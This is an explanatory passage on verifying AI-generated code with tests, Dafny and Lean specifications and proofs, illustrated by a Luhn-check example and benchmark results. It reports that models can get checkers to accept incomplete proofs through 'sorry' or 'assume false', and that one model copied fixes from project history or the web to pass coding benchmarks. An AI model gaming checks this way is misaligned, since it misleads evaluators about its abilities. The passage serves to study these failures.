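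An edit can also include a check that limits which inputs it affects. One program rewrote a few little-used units in an image classifier as gates that subtract the effect of noise. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Accuracy rose by 32.7 points on noisy images and by 0.1 on clean ones. When the researchers forced the gates to stay open, accuracy on clean images fell by 5 points.

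Two edits for low-contrast images passed the check on clean images but reduced accuracy on other sets of corrupted images, including all the noisy ones. One edit reduced accuracy on 12 of these sets and the other on 10. Accuracy fell because the edits changed the first layer for every image.

Repairs can also undo each other. Li and colleagues took a contrast program written for the original classifier and ran it on the copy that already had the noise gate. The program searched for units that do almost nothing on clean images, then cleared and reused two that held the noise gate. The network lost its correct answers on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images. The researchers then had six new contrast programs written for the edited network, with the first repair's code available and a check on noisy images after each attempt. All six left those two units alone. They improved accuracy on low-contrast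 images by 5 to 15 points and changed accuracy on noisy images by less than a quarter of a point.

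## Generated source code: tests, specifications and machine-checked proofs

The researchers who edited weights had to run each edited network on every set of inputs they cared about, because they couldn't tell from the weights alone which inputs a change affects. A language model that writes source code is just as unpredictable: it may get one request right and a nearly identical one wrong. But the code it writes has exact semantics, so a user can check the code instead of trusting the model.

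Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability p, and a check accepts every correct program along with a share e of the wrong ones. Among the accepted programs, the share that is wrong is

(1 − p)·e / (p + (1 − p)·e)

If the check is sound, e is 0 and no accepted program is wrong, whatever p is. A model that is right 5% of the time then needs about twenty attempts, but the program that passes is as correct as one from a better model. If the check accepts 1% of wrong programs, the quality of the model matters: 16% of accepted programs are wrong when p = 0.05, compared with 0.05% when p = 0.95.

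Necula's *Proof-carrying code* (1997) proposed that the supplier of a program attach a proof for the recipient's computer to check. *L3M* (2026) cites it in its design for self-extending AI agents. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent likewise writes a proof, and the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checks it. If Coq rejects the proof, the agent receives the failing step and tries again, up to thirty times.

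### The Luhn check at three levels

The weakest evidence for a generated Luhn function is a pair of example tests, here with the numbers worked out in the first section:

```python
assert luhn_valid([1,2,3,4, 5,6,7,8, 9,0,1,2, 3,4,5,2])
assert not luhn_valid([1,2,3,4, 5,6,7,8, 9,0,1,2, 3,4,5,6])
```

A program that returns true whenever the last digit is 2 passes both tests. The version with an 8-bit total also passes both, because neither test produces a total above 127.

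A formal specification covers all 10^16 strings. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and in Dafny the specification could look like this:

```dafny
function Value(d: int, i: int): int {
  if i % 2 == 1 then d
  else if 2 * d > 9 then 2 * d - 9
  else 2 * d
}

function Sum(s: seq<int>, k: int): int
  requires 0 <= k <= |s|
{
  if k == 0 then 0 else Sum(s, k - 1) + Value(s[k - 1], k - 1)
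}

method LuhnValid(s: seq<int>) returns (ok: bool)
  requires |s| == 16 && forall i :: 0 <= i < 16 ==> 0 <= s[i] <= 9
  ensures ok <==> Sum(s, 16) % 10 == 0
```

`Value` is what a digit in position i contributes, counting positions from 0, and `Sum` adds the first k contributions. The `requires` line in `LuhnValid` is the precondition that the input consists of sixteen digits. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that the result is true exactly when the total is divisible by 10. Even without a proof, a developer can use the specification to test a program on millions of random numbers, since `Sum` gives the right answers.

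For a proof, the model adds the program and enough hints for the verifier:

```dafny
{
  var total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < 16
    invariant 0 <= i <= 16
    invariant total == Sum(s, i)
  {
    var d := s[i];
    if i % 2 == 0 {
      d := 2 * d;
      if d > 9 { d := d - 9; }
    }
    total := total + d;
    i := i + 1;
  }
  ok := total % 10 == 0;
}
```

The two `invariant` lines are the only hints Dafny gets. The second is the assertion from the proof in the first section, and Dafny does the induction itself. It also checks that every access to `s[i]` is in bounds and that the loop ends.

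If the model had written `d > 10`, the proof would fail. For a 5 in a doubled position, the program would add 10 while `Value` gives 1, so the pass would break the invariant. The 8-bit version also fails verification. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but if a programmer declares a type that stops at 127, Dafny requires a proof that every addition stays within that type's range.

### What a user still has to trust

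Dafny translates these obligations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. A bug in the translation or in Z3 could cause Dafny to accept a false claim. The user also relies on the compiler that turns the Dafny program into Python or Rust, and on the machine that runs the result. Verus, a similar verifier for Rust programs, also uses an SMT solver.

Lean works differently. It is a proof assistant, in which the claim is a theorem:

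```lean
theorem luhn_correct (s : List Nat)
    (h1 : s.length = 16) (h2 : ∀ d ∈ s, d ≤ 9) :
    luhnValid s = true ↔ luhnSum s % 10 = 0
```

The proof is a complete chain of logical steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks every one. Bugs in the tools that search for the proof therefore don't put the result at risk. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), an accepted proof depends on the fixed statement, the permitted axioms and the kernel.

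The statement has to be fixed because a model could otherwise prove an easier one. Models can also get a checker to accept an incomplete or invalid proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, with a warning. In Dafny, a model can write `assume false`, and the verifier then accepts any claim, since everything follows from a false assumption. Software can search for such tricks and reject proofs that use them.

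A proof can also be about a slightly different program from the one that runs. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write solutions to programming problems in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean for the proofs. If the translation contained an error, the proof would hold only for the Lean version. The researchers tested the translation, rather than proving it correct, by running both versions on the same inputs, and they kept the 2,045 of 2,356 programs that passed every stage.

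### How often models find a proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine language models to write programs that meet them, with proofs. They call this *vericoding*, as opposed to "vibe coding", which starts from an informal description. Models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts.

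| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,330 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

No single model reached the paper's headline figures, which are on the right. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it uses Rust's actual number types, so the model must also rule out overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly on mathematical theorems, not proofs about code.

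These results are from 2025, and proof-writing has improved a lot since then. Ganguly and colleagues ran Anthropic's Fable 5, without further training, in a system that lets an agent delegate parts of a proof to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

| Benchmark (all in Lean) | Tasks | Best earlier result that Ganguly and colleagues list | Their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
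| VERINA | 189 | 100% (2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% (2026) | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% of the 143 usable tasks |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | none | 52.7% |

For the first four benchmarks, the right-hand column includes refutations as well as proofs. A refutation proves that the claim is false, meaning that the program doesn't meet its specification. On NTP4VC, nine of the 597 results were refutations. An earlier system from the company Harmonic resolved 183 of VERINA's tasks, 160 of them with proofs, so the other 23 claims appear to have been false. Another company, Logical Intelligence, reported the earlier 100% score for its own system.

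*VERINA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best result of 4.9% and acknowledged that the tasks are simple, self-contained problems. Ganguly and colleagues built AEGIS, which uses their translated Rust programs, because the older benchmarks had become too easy. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts.

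Models succeed less often when they start from a description in English and have to write the specification as well. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 problems of this kind. The model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference, then writes a program and proves that it satisfies the reference. At first, the best methods completed one of the 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, completed up to 59 with newer models and better tools. On 687 problems from VeriContest, a Rust benchmark, the best published end-to-end result was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.79% for its own system, though with a different budget for attempts and repairs.

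### Whole systems

A large system raises a different difficulty, because a proof about one function depends on many others. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that experts had already verified, including an operating system and a memory allocator. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini proved 17% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94%. Models also completed 33 proofs that the operating system's developers had not yet finished.

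Many tasks included statements of lemmas, the intermediate theorems into which experts had divided the proof. Without them, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 affected tasks fell from 92% to 87%. Its success rate on the hardest project, a controller for managing groups of servers, was 41%, at an average cost of $96 per task. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which has 500 tasks from Lean projects, likewise found that models succeed less often as the chain of definitions behind a claim gets longer. *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires models to write both the code and the proofs for libraries from GitHub.

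In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel et al., 2026), agents wrote complete key-value stores, which are databases, that keep copies of their data on several machines. One specification requires that a client who changes a value and then reads it sees the change, regardless of the order in which messages between machines arrive. Two standard coding agents each succeeded on two of seven specifications. The paper's system succeeded on all seven, taking an average of 6.8 hours and costing $106 for each. In an earlier project, proving one such store correct took 9 to 12 months of expert work.

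People wrote the seven specifications. The standard agents wrote the code first and then tried to prove it correct. The new system develops the code and proof together, with placeholders for unfinished parts. Rocq can check a file that contains placeholders, so the system can discard a bad design before writing the rest.

In the most ambitious example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verified xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines that people had written without verification in mind. Claude Code wrote the proofs under close direction. The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, roughly 240 for every line of the kernel, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

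Rocq checks the 1.6 million lines, so nobody has to read them, but a user does have to read the theorem. It guarantees, for example, that if someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages, even if several processor cores are running and the power can fail at any moment. A system that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem does not rule out one program spying on another.

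Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved the theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they have to trust Rocq and a mathematical model of the hardware, including the processor, but not the C compiler. During the work they found a bug in the processor model, which comes from the organization that maintains the RISC-V standard. In 1988, Fetzer described this gap between the abstract machine in a proof and the physical one.

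Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that one person and a group of agents produced a verified chain from an application down to a processor design in five weeks, with no human review of the proofs. This is one author's account of his own project. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, with 49,280 proof obligations. In one case the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered.

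### Faulty tests

Most generated code has no formal specification, and developers judge it by tests. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard measure of coding ability. It has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains OpenAI's decision to stop using the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details, such as a function name, that were not in the problem description. In 18.8%, they checked features that the description did not include.

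The audited problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found faults in 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, without counting any faults among the other 362.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the complete set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

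Tests that reject correct programs also make the accepted ones less trustworthy. If fewer correct programs pass while the number of wrong ones that pass stays the same, the wrong ones make up a larger share of those accepted.

A model can also pass the tests without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied the solution from the project's history of changes. Hyrax (2026), a software company, summarizes an investigation by the makers of the code editor Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web for 63% of the problems it solved. When the investigators blocked access to both, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix.

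A copied fix may be good code, and someone who needs only that fix loses nothing. A user who checks the program itself doesn't need to know how the model produced it. But a benchmark score should predict how the model will do on new problems, which have no published fix to copy, so how the model reached its answer matters when scoring it.

### Faulty specifications

Specifications can be faulty too. Suppose the postcondition of `LuhnValid` had an arrow in one direction:

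```dafny
  ensures ok ==> Sum(s, 16) % 10 == 0
```

Under this specification, the total must be divisible by 10 if the result is true. A program that always returns false satisfies it, so Dafny would accept the proof even though the program would reject every genuine card.

To measure how much accepted proofs can leave out, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs from descriptions. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only properties such as that the program ends and never reads outside a list. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the separate specification. The other postconditions may still be meaningful, since a good postcondition doesn't always need such a definition.

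The instructions were the cause, because the example given to the model had no postcondition. It had only a list of expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. In the researchers' own system, which requires a postcondition tied to the specification, 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the tools are right, the specifications for those programs must be wrong.

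People also make such mistakes. Sosso and colleagues had AI agents audit CLEVER and found errors in 80 of its 161 human-written reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in how the requirement was expressed in Lean. Fifteen had "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was correct. For the Luhn function, the correct form is "if the input has sixteen digits, the answer follows the rule". With "and" in place of "if", the specification requires every input to have sixteen digits, so no program can satisfy it for a fifteen-digit input.

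Trying to prove a program correct exposes a specification that is impossible to satisfy, because the proof fails, but it usually doesn't expose one that is too weak. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed reference specifications. Another 13 problems had sound reference specifications, but the English description had more than one reasonable reading, often about unusual inputs.

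A specification can lose part of its meaning when it is translated from one language to another. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

Ordinary tests of the specification, rather than the program, can catch many of these errors. VeriContest turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on both right and wrong answers. The weak Luhn postcondition accepts the wrong answer "false" for the valid number 1234 5678 9012 3452, so this one test is enough to reveal the fault.

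Another check is to prove something the rule is known to imply, such as that changing one digit of a valid card number makes the number invalid. Suppose `Value` omitted the step that subtracts 9. A 0 and a 5 in a doubled position would then contribute 0 and 10, which leave the same remainder when divided by 10, so changing one into the other would go unnoticed. The theorem would be false, and a failed proof would point to the mistake.

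### Code or weights for a generated program

Code has clear advantages for a rule that someone can state. A programmer can read the Luhn function in a minute, while the network for the same rule has 31,298 weights. The proof of the Dafny version needs two invariants. With 16 replaced by the length of the input, the same invariants cover card numbers of any even length.

Faults in code are also easier to trace. If the function gives a wrong answer, a programmer can print `total` after each digit and compare it with `Sum(s, i)`. The first difference identifies the digit and the faulty line. A trained network also computes intermediate values, but nobody has specified what they should be, so a programmer has nothing to compare them with.

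Tests, specifications and proofs don't help decide whether an email is urgent. Generated code will give an answer for every email, but it has to apply some rule to do so. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on restaurant reviews, generated Python did about as well as guessing.

A stronger argument for using weights for such tasks is that a proof only moves the approximation from the program to the specification, where it is harder to see. Whether an email is urgent depends only on the recipient's judgment. The recipient's labels directly measure how far a program is from what they want, whereas a specification is another guess at it. Experts got half of CLEVER's specifications wrong, even though those were for short exercises with exact answers. On this argument, a network that agrees with its user on 95% of emails is more useful than a program proved to follow a rule that doesn't match the user's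 judgment.

This argument is convincing for the judgment itself. But the 95% applies only to emails like those in the test, and the rest of the program can still have exact requirements. Dafny lets a programmer declare a function without showing how it works, and the verifier assumes only what the declaration states. If a programmer declares the network as a function that returns true or false, Dafny can prove that the program never deletes a message, whichever label the network gives it, but it cannot prove that urgent messages come first.
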